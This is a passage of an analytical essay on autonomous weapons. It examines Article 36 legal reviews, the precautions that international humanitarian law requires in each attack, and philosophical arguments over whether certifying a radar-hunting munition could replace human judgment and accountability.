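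More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but most of them probably neglect Article 36, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out such reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but both review new weapons, which the United States regards as policy, not a legal duty. Some states have standing committees for these reviews, though Article 36 would allow a single official to do them. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely check how thorough they were.

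The reviewers are lawyers who depend on other people's evidence, such as test results, computer models and technical specifications. Buchan worries that developers often cannot explain why a neural network does what it does. Without an explanation, he writes, a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". This seems a little harsh, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But the explanation matters when the surroundings change, because reviewers who do not know whether a network recognises the vehicle or the ground beneath it cannot tell whether a result from one place will hold in another.

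Buchan says that if the engineers can't satisfy the reviewers, the reviewers may have to limit the weapon to defence or to stable, predictable places, or require direct human control throughout its use. This last requirement would keep the operator whom defenders of the strong version hoped the review would replace.

### What the law requires in each attack

Article 57 of the Protocol lists precautions for "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and other articles protect civilians and soldiers who surrender. The United States is not bound by the treaty, but Schmitt and Thurnher consider most of its rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds every state. The table separates what engineers could build into the munition from what someone would have to find out at the time of the attack.

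| Duty | What engineers could fix in advance | What depends on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the target is a military objective | The shape and signals of a radar vehicle | Whether this object is one, and whether destroying it still offers an advantage |
| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | A recognition score below which the weapon holds its fire | What the person is doing, and why |
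| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | The size of the blast and a limit on people nearby | Who is nearby, and what destroying this target would gain |
| Choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm | A smaller warhead, or a way to call off the dive | Which other weapons are available, and whether the attack can wait |
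| Cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | A rule to break off when the sensors detect certain things | Anything the sensors were not built to notice |
| Spare people who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight | Recognition of some common gestures | What a gesture means at that moment |

Recognising a military objective is the judgment that engineers can come closest to settling before an attack. The law defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars usually qualify by their nature. Other objects qualify only because of where they are or how the enemy uses or intends to use them. In an example from the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a civilian vehicle that soldiers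 requisition to reach the front is a target only while they are using it.

The munition is fairly easy to justify legally if it attacks only purpose-built radar vehicles. Attacks on radars hidden in delivery vans are harder to justify, because a van is a lawful target only if the enemy has converted it.

Doubt about whether a person may be attacked is harder to resolve in advance. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same thing whether he is stealing to help the enemy or for his own profit. Soldiers may attack him during the theft only in the first case, because he is then taking part in the fighting.

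Surrender has no agreed signal either. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that treat it as a request to talk. This matters less for the munition than for a weapon that targets soldiers, because a radar is still a military objective after its crew surrenders. But the munition would not detect the crew standing beside the vehicle with their hands up.

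Software can help weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Armed forces already estimate the harm from a planned strike using the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that engineers could program an autonomous weapon to make similar estimates. They expect military advantage to be much harder to estimate, because it depends on the course of the war. In their example, destroying a command post in a strike that kills five civilians gains more early in a conflict than it does once the enemy's forces are in disarray.

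A commander could set a limit for one mission, for example by programming the munition not to attack if it detects more than two people near the radar. She would base that number on what she knew about the operation, so the limit would reflect her judgment. An engineer who set it years earlier would have to guess how much destroying a radar would matter in some future battle.

### A suitable weapon in a suitable place

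Schmitt and Thurnher, who wrote against Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, point out that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers can be lawful where there are no civilians. An army might use it against a tank formation in remote desert, or a navy might launch it from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Using the same weapon along a road with both military and civilian traffic could be unlawful. Users would have to be able to confine it to an area, and arguably to a period, because few places stay free of civilians for long. Where civilians might be present, users would also have to switch on any sensor that helped the weapon distinguish them from military targets.

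William Boothby, a British authority on weapons law, likewise holds that a suitable autonomous weapon can comply with the law in a suitable setting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy these weapons.

Schmitt and Thurnher also object to holding machines to a higher standard than people. They note that enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and nobody has concluded that rifles are indiscriminate because soldiers are sometimes deceived. They add that pilots lawfully fire at aircraft beyond visual range, and they cite the Black Hawk and *Vincennes* shootdowns as errors by people.

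This is a convincing argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but it gives less support to the claim that testing can replace judgment. The attack in the desert example is lawful mainly because the desert is empty, just as the Phalanx is safe mainly because the sea around it is empty. Officials can approve a munition for empty deserts years in advance, but they cannot know then which stretch of desert will be empty when a commander wants to attack, or whether it will stay empty for the next hour.

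### The Red Cross position

The ICRC holds that a machine may perform technical tasks, but a person must make the legal judgments, such as whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact object, time or place of a strike. She must therefore satisfy herself beforehand that every strike it might make throughout the area and period of its search would be lawful, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee.

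In the ICRC's view, each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the legal assessment has to come before launch. This does not require somebody to look at each target just before impact. The ICRC cites a landmine treaty that applies several of the rules for attacks when soldiers lay the mine, long before anyone steps on it.

The ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher therefore agree more than their reputations suggest. Both could accept some searches in an empty desert but object to searches on a crowded road. They differ more over weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban, and over software that nobody can explain. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand and predict to firing blind, and it lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be too unpredictable. The munition's network might be too unpredictable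 even if its engineers froze it before launch, although freezing it would avoid the ICRC's greatest worry, that a weapon may change its behaviour during an attack.

The ICRC almost directly rejects the strong claim that a legal review before fielding can replace precautions in each attack. It says a built-in safeguard, such as a mechanism that deactivates the weapon, does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. Instructions given before an attack are not enough either, because the attacker must keep doing whatever is feasible to cancel the attack if it becomes unlawful. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that let a person step in and prevent civilian harm, the law may require its use.

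"Feasible" here means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander with a working data link might have to keep an operator watching the feed, but might have no way to do so if the enemy jammed the link. Jamming can therefore affect which precautions the law requires, though it can't excuse a launch that was too dangerous to begin with.

The ICRC's reading is very influential but does not bind states, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires. Existing law is also less strict than the treaty the ICRC wants, since the rule against excessive civilian harm implies that lawful attacks sometimes harm civilians. A radar search near a few farms is therefore not automatically unlawful today.

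Armed forces already observe many of the limits the ICRC wants. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and often under supervision. The ICRC (2026) warns that these constraints on places and targets have recently begun to loosen.

### A review that covers the weapon's functions

Reviewers have traditionally left most of the rules on targeting to commanders, because commanders chose the targets. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, three specialists in weapons law, argue that if a weapon does part of the targeting, reviewers should also examine whether it does so lawfully. Copeland (2024) calls this a "functional" approach, covering both weapons law and the targeting rules that apply to the autonomous function.

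Such a review could put the munition through tests that an ordinary review might skip. Testers could park a bus beside a radar to see whether the munition broke off its dive, or hide half of a vehicle under a tarpaulin to see whether it refrained from attacking. If it failed, the reviewers could require a design change or forbid its use wherever buses run. This seems a clear improvement, since otherwise nobody might check the munition's targeting against the law until a commander already had it.

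Supporters of a wider review also want it to continue through the weapon's life, as Australia's guide to reviews provides. But Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change, which would not include making a drone lighter to save fuel. Retraining the munition to recognise radars in delivery vans would surely be a material change.

A change in the enemy's behaviour is a harder case. If the enemy began putting radar-like loads on civilian trucks, the munition's error rate could rise a hundredfold without any change to the munition. On Buchan's reading, the munition might not need a new review, even though its expected use would no longer resemble the use the lawyers had approved. Continuous review would be more likely to catch the problem, but it would add work for the few people qualified to do it.

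Even a functional review can't settle in advance how much civilian harm a future target would justify. The reviewers could avoid the question by approving the munition only for places without civilians. An army that wanted to use it anywhere else would need someone to make that judgment at the time of the attack.

### What a commander may take from the tests

A commander may rely on test data when she judges whether a particular weapon will behave lawfully in a particular place, but she must still make that judgment herself. Buchan similarly describes the review as a way for commanders to learn how they can use a complicated weapon lawfully.

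He gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. It does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewers turn these results into a checklist, and the commander checks the ground and the forecast before sending the vehicle out. Australia's guide similarly allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful and attach "employment considerations".

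Commanders already rely on tests in this way. An officer planning an air strike uses testers' measurements of the bomb's blast to estimate who might be hurt. The law also judges her on the information reasonably available at the time. Schmitt and Thurnher give the case of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack was proportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive.

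By the same reasoning, a commander who relied on the munition's tested error rate and hit a truck because of an undiscovered fault would not necessarily have broken the law. Her reliance would stop being reasonable once she had evidence that the tested rate did not hold. If two munitions had struck trucks in that morning's snow, she could not justify launching a third in the same weather by citing the certificate.

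She also has to know something about the limits of the tests. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what, if anything, could trigger it besides enemy military vehicles. On this view, besides the munition's error rate of 1 truck in 1,000, she would need to know what the misidentified trucks had in common, such as ladders on their roofs, so that she could ask whether similar trucks use the roads in question.

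The ICRC adds that users need to understand how the sensors work, what the weapon looks for, and how darkness, weather, jamming and decoys affect it. Commanders can learn this without becoming statisticians. An officer can use laser-guided bombs without understanding the optics, as long as she knows that smoke can block the laser. Commanders could probably learn enough about the munition from a single page stating, for example, that testers had flown it over dry, open country, that it had mistaken trucks with ladders for radars, and that nobody had tried it in snow.

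A commander who had that page and ignored it would be in a weak legal position. If the army had never given it to her, more of the blame would presumably fall on the people who approved the weapon and trained her. Reviews are often classified, so the army needs a procedure for getting the conditions they set to the officers who launch the weapon.

### An empty desert and a town at market time

Suppose the commander wants to destroy a radar before her aircraft fly through its area. The radar is somewhere in 100 square kilometres of desert, the enemy is jamming her data links, and only an autonomous munition can find it in time. Testers have flown the munition over similar ground. A reconnaissance aircraft has just searched the area and found two civilian trucks and no camps. She limits the munition's search to one hour.

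With the standard recognition threshold and the search model used earlier for busier areas, the munition has about a 95% chance of attacking the radar and a 5% chance of attacking nothing. Its chance of attacking a truck is about 1 in 1,000. When she weighs this risk, she may consider what destroying the radar would contribute to the whole air operation. The ICRC accepts this approach for loitering weapons sent against radars in a larger attack on air defences. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument clearly supports this launch. The ICRC might still object to the use of a neural network or to the presence of the two trucks.

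She can base much of her decision on the test data, but only together with the survey. If the survey were a day old, or if refugees were moving towards the area, she would have to check the area again before launching, even though the munition and its certificate were the same.

Suppose the radar has moved into a town on market day, among 2,000 trucks. Under the same model, the munition has a 41% chance of attacking the radar and a 58% chance of attacking a truck. This closely matches one of the ICRC's examples of an indiscriminate attack, in which a user uses an autonomous weapon against military vehicles even though civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger it. A more valuable radar would not make the launch lawful, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks has no exception for important targets.

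Better software could remove that objection without making the attack lawful. A munition that never mistakes a truck for a radar could still strike a radar parked beside stalls in a market square and kill shoppers. Whether the expected deaths are excessive depends on what the enemy is using the radar for that afternoon. If the radar is likely to stay where it is, the commander also has to consider waiting until night, when the square may be empty and the same attack may be lawful. She cannot learn from tests of the munition whether her aircraft can wait that long.

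The hardest case is between the desert and the town. With 200 trucks in the area, the standard munition has about a 10% chance of attacking one. The Protocol sets no percentage above which the risk of a mistake makes an attack indiscriminate. For a single launch, the commander can say she expects to hit the radar, but over 50 such launches she should expect to hit about five trucks.

A lawyer could treat the danger to the drivers as incidental harm, weigh it against the value of destroying the radar, and might well decide in favour of launching. Another could answer that the munition would be aiming at the trucks, and that no military advantage excuses an attack on civilian vehicles. The second view seems closer to the ICRC's, but a 10% risk is a less clear case than the town. The commander can sometimes avoid the question by having the munition search a smaller area or by waiting for the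 traffic to thin. If either is feasible, the duty to take precautions may require it.

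## Whether a reliable enough weapon would still need human judgment

Suppose the radar-hunting munition's tested error rates hold everywhere, in snow as well as on a dry range, and its commander uses it only where the law allows. The first three premises of the claim are then true. The fourth, that an attack is lawful and justified as long as the weapon meets its specification, is still open, partly because people can obey the law and still act immorally, as the philosopher Kevin Schieman points out.

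"Judgment" here covers two tasks. An operator watching the video feed identifies the object, for example as a radar vehicle rather than a cement mixer. She also decides whether destroying it now is justified, given the bus beside it and what the attack would gain. A munition could be much better than she is at identifying objects and still have no way to decide whether an attack is justified.

### A weapon treated like a bridge

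Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make the most careful philosophical case for relying on certification. They start with the example of a bridge. Engineers cannot build a bridge that will never fall down, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be, and they call this its *tolerance level*. It might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years washes it away, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

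Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for weapons in the same way. A regulator decides how reliably the weapon must attack only legitimate targets, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the approved conditions. Some civilians will still die, but in their view nobody deserves blame for those deaths if everyone has done their job. Their hypothetical example is a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

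If that standard is applied to vehicles instead of people, the radar-hunting munition would easily meet it in the nearly empty desert, where it would attack about one truck for every 900 radar vehicles. With 200 trucks in the square, it would fail, attacking one truck for every nine radar vehicles. It would still fail at the strict setting, attacking about one truck for every 67 radar vehicles.

One objection is that people who cross a bridge choose to do so and gain something from it, while a truck driver in a war zone has not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller reply that the driver is already in danger from human soldiers. They compare him to villagers in a valley that floods. Building a dam upstream adds the danger that it might burst, but the villagers are still safer if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

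A weapon must therefore put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and must make that risk as low as technology allows. A weapon that protects its owner's soldiers by endangering civilians does not meet these conditions. Simpson and Müller do not claim that meeting both is enough, and mention, for example, that such weapons may make governments too willing to go to war. They favour regulation over a ban.

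Simpson and Müller's argument is convincing when applied to recognition errors. Societies accept some deaths from drugs, cars and bridges, and it would be odd to demand perfection only from weapons that were safer than the soldiers they replaced. But a bridge only has to stay up, while an autonomous weapon may also have to determine whether an attack is justified. Simpson and Müller's examples are mostly about telling armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary traffic. They note only briefly that an enemy using human shields would require the software to calculate proportionality, which is most of what people mean when they say a weapon needs judgment.

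### Which humans the weapon has to beat

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It may have better sensors, and it feels no anger or fear. It also doesn't have to force new information to fit earlier expectations, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done. Arkin does not expect machines to be perfect, and he lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems.

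His main evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Some 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

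These figures are disturbing, and they support Arkin's view that emotion leads to abuse. But they measure soldiers' self-reported attitudes and conduct, not how often a soldier mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. The munition would not commit such abuse, but that is little evidence of how well it would choose targets.

The munition would replace a remote operator watching a screen, not an angry infantryman in a street. The operator can hold fire without endangering herself. Arkin's argument about self-protection is therefore largely an argument for keeping people out of range, which remotely operated weapons already do.

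*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) uses a more relevant comparison, asking whether an autonomous weapon obeys the law of war as well as human-controlled systems, such as drones, do on average. If it does, the article argues, a state is obliged to use it, because fewer soldiers would suffer psychological harm or carry guilt for killing. Alexander, a US Navy officer, is more doubtful in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) that such weapons will protect people from this harm and guilt, and describes "moral enmeshment" in teams of humans and machines. A commander who launches 50 munitions and later learns that five hit trucks may well feel that she killed the drivers.

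Even the average drone crew may be the wrong standard, because an army can choose its crews, let them sleep and give them the munition's recognition software. The munition might do better than a tired operator working alone but worse than a rested one using the software. If jamming prevents an operator from controlling the weapon, the munition has to be compared with whatever the army would do instead. A munition that sometimes hits trucks could save many lives compared with an artillery barrage across the whole area, but it might save none compared with waiting a day.

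The method of measuring errors also matters. A test with photographs compares recognition, but in an attack an operator who is unsure can look again from another side, ask a colleague or wait for the vehicle to move. Over whole attacks she may therefore make fewer errors than she does with photographs, or she may make more because she is bored or a superior is pressing her to fire. A fair trial would give crews and munitions the same few hundred searches and count the trucks each attacked and the radars each missed.

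### Lower risk on average, higher risk for some

Suppose the munition does better in that trial, and an army that uses it would kill fewer civilians. Simpson and Müller accept that the total number of civilian deaths is not all that matters. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying and a government can reduce the danger. The table shows the starting point, Lenman's two policies, and a third that Simpson and Müller add.

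| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Make most people much safer and a minority less safe | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the others | 10 |

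The policy with 11 expected deaths saves nine more people than halving everyone's risk, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were. Lenman thinks that whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it, and nobody could justify this one to those million people. Simpson and Müller agree, and argue that a good autonomous weapon would change people's risks in a way that resembles the last row. The attacking side's soldiers would be out of danger, and civilians would be safer than before, though still at some risk.

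An autonomous munition that kills fewer civilians overall could still put some of them at greater risk. In a hypothetical campaign, 10,000 trucks use the roads and human crews would hit 10 of them at random, so each truck has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit. The munition would hit only five, but all five would be among the 500 trucks that carry ladders. The builders and roofers who drive those trucks would face a 1 in 100 chance of being hit, ten times their risk from human crews.

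By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, an army should not use the munition until engineers have fixed the errors it makes with ladders, but a regulator who saw only its average error rate would approve it. Testers would therefore have to report error rates for different kinds of vehicle and driver, and the certificate would have to limit the highest of those rates. Human crews would need the same scrutiny, because people also make more mistakes about some groups than others. A nervous soldier, for example, is probably more suspicious of a young man than of an old woman.

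Unfamiliar mistakes are also worrying, even when they are fewer, because people cannot protect themselves from mistakes they cannot predict. People who approach a checkpoint slow down and keep their hands in view because they can guess what would frighten a soldier, but a roofer could not guess that a weapon would mistake his ladder for a radar. An army could warn drivers which trucks its weapon mistakes for targets, but the enemy could then use those trucks as decoys.

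A safer weapon may also encourage more attacks. If each of 10 missions with human crews has a 2% chance of hitting a truck, the army should expect to hit 0.2 trucks. If it then launches 100 munitions, each with a 1% chance, it should expect to hit one, so the drivers are in more danger even though each mission is safer. Simpson and Müller define the risk as what civilians face from a force's operations, so their first condition covers this increase, but a certificate for a single munition doesn't.

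### Deciding whether an attack is justified

Certification can largely replace a person's judgment in recognizing targets. Whether an object is a radar vehicle does not depend on anyone's plans, and testers can inspect the object to check the munition's answer. If the munition recognizes targets better than its operator, letting her overrule it may do harm, because she will sometimes veto a correct answer. She would still help if she made different mistakes from the munition and could tell which of its answers to doubt. For example, almost anyone can see that a man on a ladder is mending a roof, even if the munition mistakes him for a target.

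It is hard to see how anyone would test whether the munition attacks only when an attack is justified. Testers could show 1,000 scenes to a panel of experienced officers and lawyers and ask whether they would attack in each one. If the panel members agreed with each other on 900 scenes, the munition's score on those would measure how often it matched their answer. The other 100 would have no correct answer to score against. The panel would also need to know what each attack would gain, which the testers would have to invent.

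Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three American philosophers, argued in 2015 that there is a problem in principle with leaving moral judgment to a machine. The philosopher John Danaher sets out their reasoning in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. A machine could exercise moral judgment only if people could reduce that judgment to a complete list of principles, which many philosophers think is impossible. John McDowell wrote that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment relies on general principles at all.

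Suppose engineers forbid the munition to attack when there are people within 50 metres. It would then spare every radar whose crew was standing beside it. They could add an exception that allows attacks near people in uniform, but army medics wear uniforms too, and the law protects them. They could then exclude anyone wearing a red cross from that exception. Each change improves the rule but still leaves cases that the engineers did not think of.

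Danaher replies that a machine does not need the list, because machine learning can infer a pattern from thousands of cases without anyone stating the principle. He also doubts that anybody can prove a limit on what future machines will do. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise calls it outdated to think of AI as only following rules. This is a good answer to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's claim about machines, and AI's progress since 2015 has strengthened it.

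It gives much less support to the claim about certification. If nobody can write the judgment down, testers have no specification to verify it against and would have to rely on sample cases. A pattern learned from cases may depend on something irrelevant, as when networks identified vehicles by the ground around them. Defenders of the fourth premise must therefore choose between explicit rules, which engineers can verify but which will sometimes be wrong, and learned judgment, which might be wiser but is much harder to certify.

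Supporters of certification could also let the person who launches the weapon decide whether the attack is justified, and certify only that the weapon will recognise targets and obey the limits she sets. This solution is attractive, but it supports only the weak version of the claim that certification can replace human judgment.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds growing agreement that people can exercise judgment before they deploy a weapon. It also finds that some people insist on human control, for example so that they can assign responsibility, while others want only to preserve human intent. With the munition, the difference between control and intent may be small, because the commander intended to destroy radars and the munition looks for nothing else. With an agentic system, the difference could be large. A commander might order such a system to keep an air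 corridor open until morning and leave it to choose the targets. Her order would express her intention, but she would not have judged whether destroying any of those targets was justified.

Judgment also includes deciding not to attack a target that the law allows. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not fire, because the man seemed too much like himself. No law required this, and an engineer could hardly have listed it among the exceptions. Armies may not want such restraint. Arkin cites a famous claim that only 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a typical engagement, and relates it to a lack of "offensive spirit". Historians have since doubted the figure. If it is even partly right, reluctance to kill has spared many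 people whom soldiers could lawfully have shot, and has probably also led to the deaths of some of the soldiers' comrades.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser admit that machines may make fewer factual mistakes than people and react faster. Danaher gives an example with invented figures, in which a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Given those error rates, many people would prefer the machine.

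The three philosophers answer with a second argument, that killing in war must be done for the right reasons. A soldier might enlist because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. Even if he followed every rule and killed only lawful targets, most people would think something was wrong with sending him. A machine doesn't hate anyone, but it doesn't act for the right reasons either, because it doesn't understand why a target matters.

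*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers, unlike ideal ones, are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon differs morally from a bullet because it chooses whom to kill. They are replying to the argument that a bullet has no reasons for killing either, yet nobody objects to bullets for that, so what seems to matter is why somebody fired. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to a moral objection that an ordinary landmine escapes, because only the first chooses its victims.

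They think the lives saved by a better weapon can outweigh the objection, so they do not conclude that armies should keep the ordinary landmine. The same goes for autonomous weapons that are much better than soldiers. So even if their argument is sound, it gives a reason for wanting a person to decide that very high reliability could override. A slight advantage over the people the munition replaced would not be enough.

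### Who is to blame

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different problem in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A court could try a human pilot who did this. Sparrow argues that the designers are not responsible, because they built a machine that learns and acts in ways they could not predict, and that the commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the attack. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for each killing.

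Simpson and Müller answer with the example of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle may be too young to be fully responsible for what he does, but the adults who armed him are responsible for the result because they gave a dangerous task to someone who was not competent to do it. By the same reasoning, officers and politicians who send out a weapon that lacks the necessary competence are responsible for the people it wrongly kills. Schieman also argues in *The Soldier's Share* that existing moral ideas about war are enough to settle who is to blame.

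The reply works especially well for the munition, which does not learn and cannot choose its own goals. If it attacks soldiers who have surrendered, investigators can ask whether the testers tried that situation, whether the certificate excluded it and whether the commander was told. The Gradient goes further than most in treating robots' own responsibility as a serious possibility, but it would be difficult to hold a munition responsible when the attack destroys it.

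When everybody has met the standard, nobody is to blame for the deaths that still occur. Simpson and Müller accept this and compare these deaths to the side effects of mefloquine, a malaria drug. Suppose regulators allow the drug to cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000. The company that sells it is responsible for the patients who hallucinate, and may owe them compensation, even though it did nothing wrong. Honest mistakes by careful pilots also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, so it is hard to object to autonomous weapons alone on this ground.

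Regulators check that a drug stays within its limit by counting the patients who took it and the patients who fell ill, but armies rarely publish the equivalent figures for a weapon. Without those figures, nobody outside the army could check the claim that "everybody met the standard", and the driver's family would not know whom to ask for compensation.

### What the people killed are owed

Sparrow also makes an argument, taken from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, that would apply even if investigators could always find somebody to blame. Nagel wrote in 1972 that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier who shoots an enemy can still regard him as a person. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations from 2010 to 2016, made a similar objection based on dignity. He thought people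 should not die because a machine has processed them as data, with no human considering whether they should live and nobody they could appeal to.

This objection applies whatever the error rate, because even a munition that never hit a truck by mistake would kill the radar's crew without anyone having thought about those particular people.

People who reject the claim that killing by machine is especially disrespectful usually point to artillery. Gunners fire at map coordinates and may never learn whom they killed, yet few people think this shows a special lack of respect. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human combatant kills a soldier. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other people, as part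 of a kind of contract between combatants, and that an attacker cannot transfer that permission to a machine. But probably few soldiers understand the contract this way. Someone who has accepted the risk of an artillery barrage may not care whether a person or a machine chose the coordinates.

Nagel allowed that what counts as an insult depends partly on convention, and Simpson and Müller think the horror of armed robots will fade as people get used to them, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. This prediction about people's feelings is risky. Soldiers were familiar with poison gas by 1918, yet governments banned its use in war seven years later. Long experience of anti-personnel landmines also made people less willing to accept them.

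Sparrow's position is more moderate than his reputation suggests. In *Robots and respect*, he finds that the usual criticisms do not rule out using autonomous weapons ethically in limited roles against particular kinds of target, though he doubts that using them against insurgents or infantry in cities will be ethical for the foreseeable future. He also thinks the argument from respect has weaker foundations than some critics claim but is strong enough to support a demand for a ban.

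The objection is most persuasive for weapons that target individual people. It is weaker for the munition, which looks for a vehicle, and for the Phalanx, which normally shoots at missiles with nobody in them. Putting an operator back in charge is not enough to meet the objection, because an operator with 12 seconds to approve each of 50 munitions' targets can hardly consider the life of anyone in the picture. If respect requires someone to have really thought about the people about to die, many attacks that humans carry out today also fail to meet that standard.

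### The trust soldiers give one another

Corn points out that armies already deploy soldiers without being certain how they will behave. No army requires a recruit to identify 2,995 trucks without a mistake. If a few months' training is enough for a frightened young soldier, a defender of the munition can ask why a far longer test record isn't enough for a weapon.

Roff and Danks distinguish two meanings of "trust" in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, slides on an argument they published as an article in 2018. Soldiers give their equipment *thin* trust, which requires only that the equipment be predictable and reliable in known conditions. They have to give one another *thick* trust, because their training cannot cover everything. A soldier cannot always know what a comrade will do in a new situation, but she knows enough about his reasons and values to expect something sensible.

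Roff and Danks think neither kind of trust suits an autonomous weapon. It is less predictable than a rifle because it can behave in new ways even in familiar conditions, and it has no human beliefs or desires that would help a soldier understand it. They conclude that, at least in the near future, greater autonomy will reduce trust. They suggest three remedies, which an army might have to combine. A specialist could work with one weapon as a handler works with a dog. The whole unit could train with it, beginning on low-stakes missions. Or the military could change how it develops and buys such weapons, so that everybody involved understands them.

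Roff and Danks have in mind machines that plan and adapt to changes around them. The munition does neither, and if its error rates held in all conditions, thin trust would be enough for recognition. Soldiers already rely on the accuracy of guns fired by crews they have never met. There is also some evidence that they do not insist on shared values. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that US service members' trust in AI partners depends on technical specifications, on how effective they think the machines are, and on oversight by regulators. A certificate covers similar things, although service members as a whole were doubtful about fighting alongside such machines.

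Thin trust is not enough for deciding whether to attack at all. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that AI researchers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that notice when the context has changed. He wants a person to look at the weapon and its surroundings and decide whether to start the mission, because the weapon may be impossible to recall afterwards.

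The comparison with soldiers also leaves out why an army can learn so much about a person from a short test. A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour on a dry morning and license her to drive in snow for the rest of her life, because examiners know a great deal about people in general. They know that someone who brakes for a child in dry weather will also brake for one in snow. In terms of the earlier calculation, examiners start with a lot of justified confidence, so they need few trials. Nobody has comparable experience with neural networks, which may pass a test for reasons that would never occur to a person.

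A recruit's certificate also differs from the munition's because it allows him to judge for himself both what a target is and whether attacking it is justified. He does so under officers who can question him afterwards and courts that can punish him. The munition has passed only a recognition test. Soldiers take vehicle-recognition tests too, and a high score qualifies them to report what they see but does not by itself entitle them to decide when to fire.

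That leaves open how well soldiers make those decisions. In the survey that Arkin cites, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their training. An autonomous weapon that held its fire in such situations might well do better. But it would have to recognise that the situation was difficult, and testing how well it recognises radar vehicles cannot show whether it would.

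## Assurance after fielding: operating limits, monitors and re-testing

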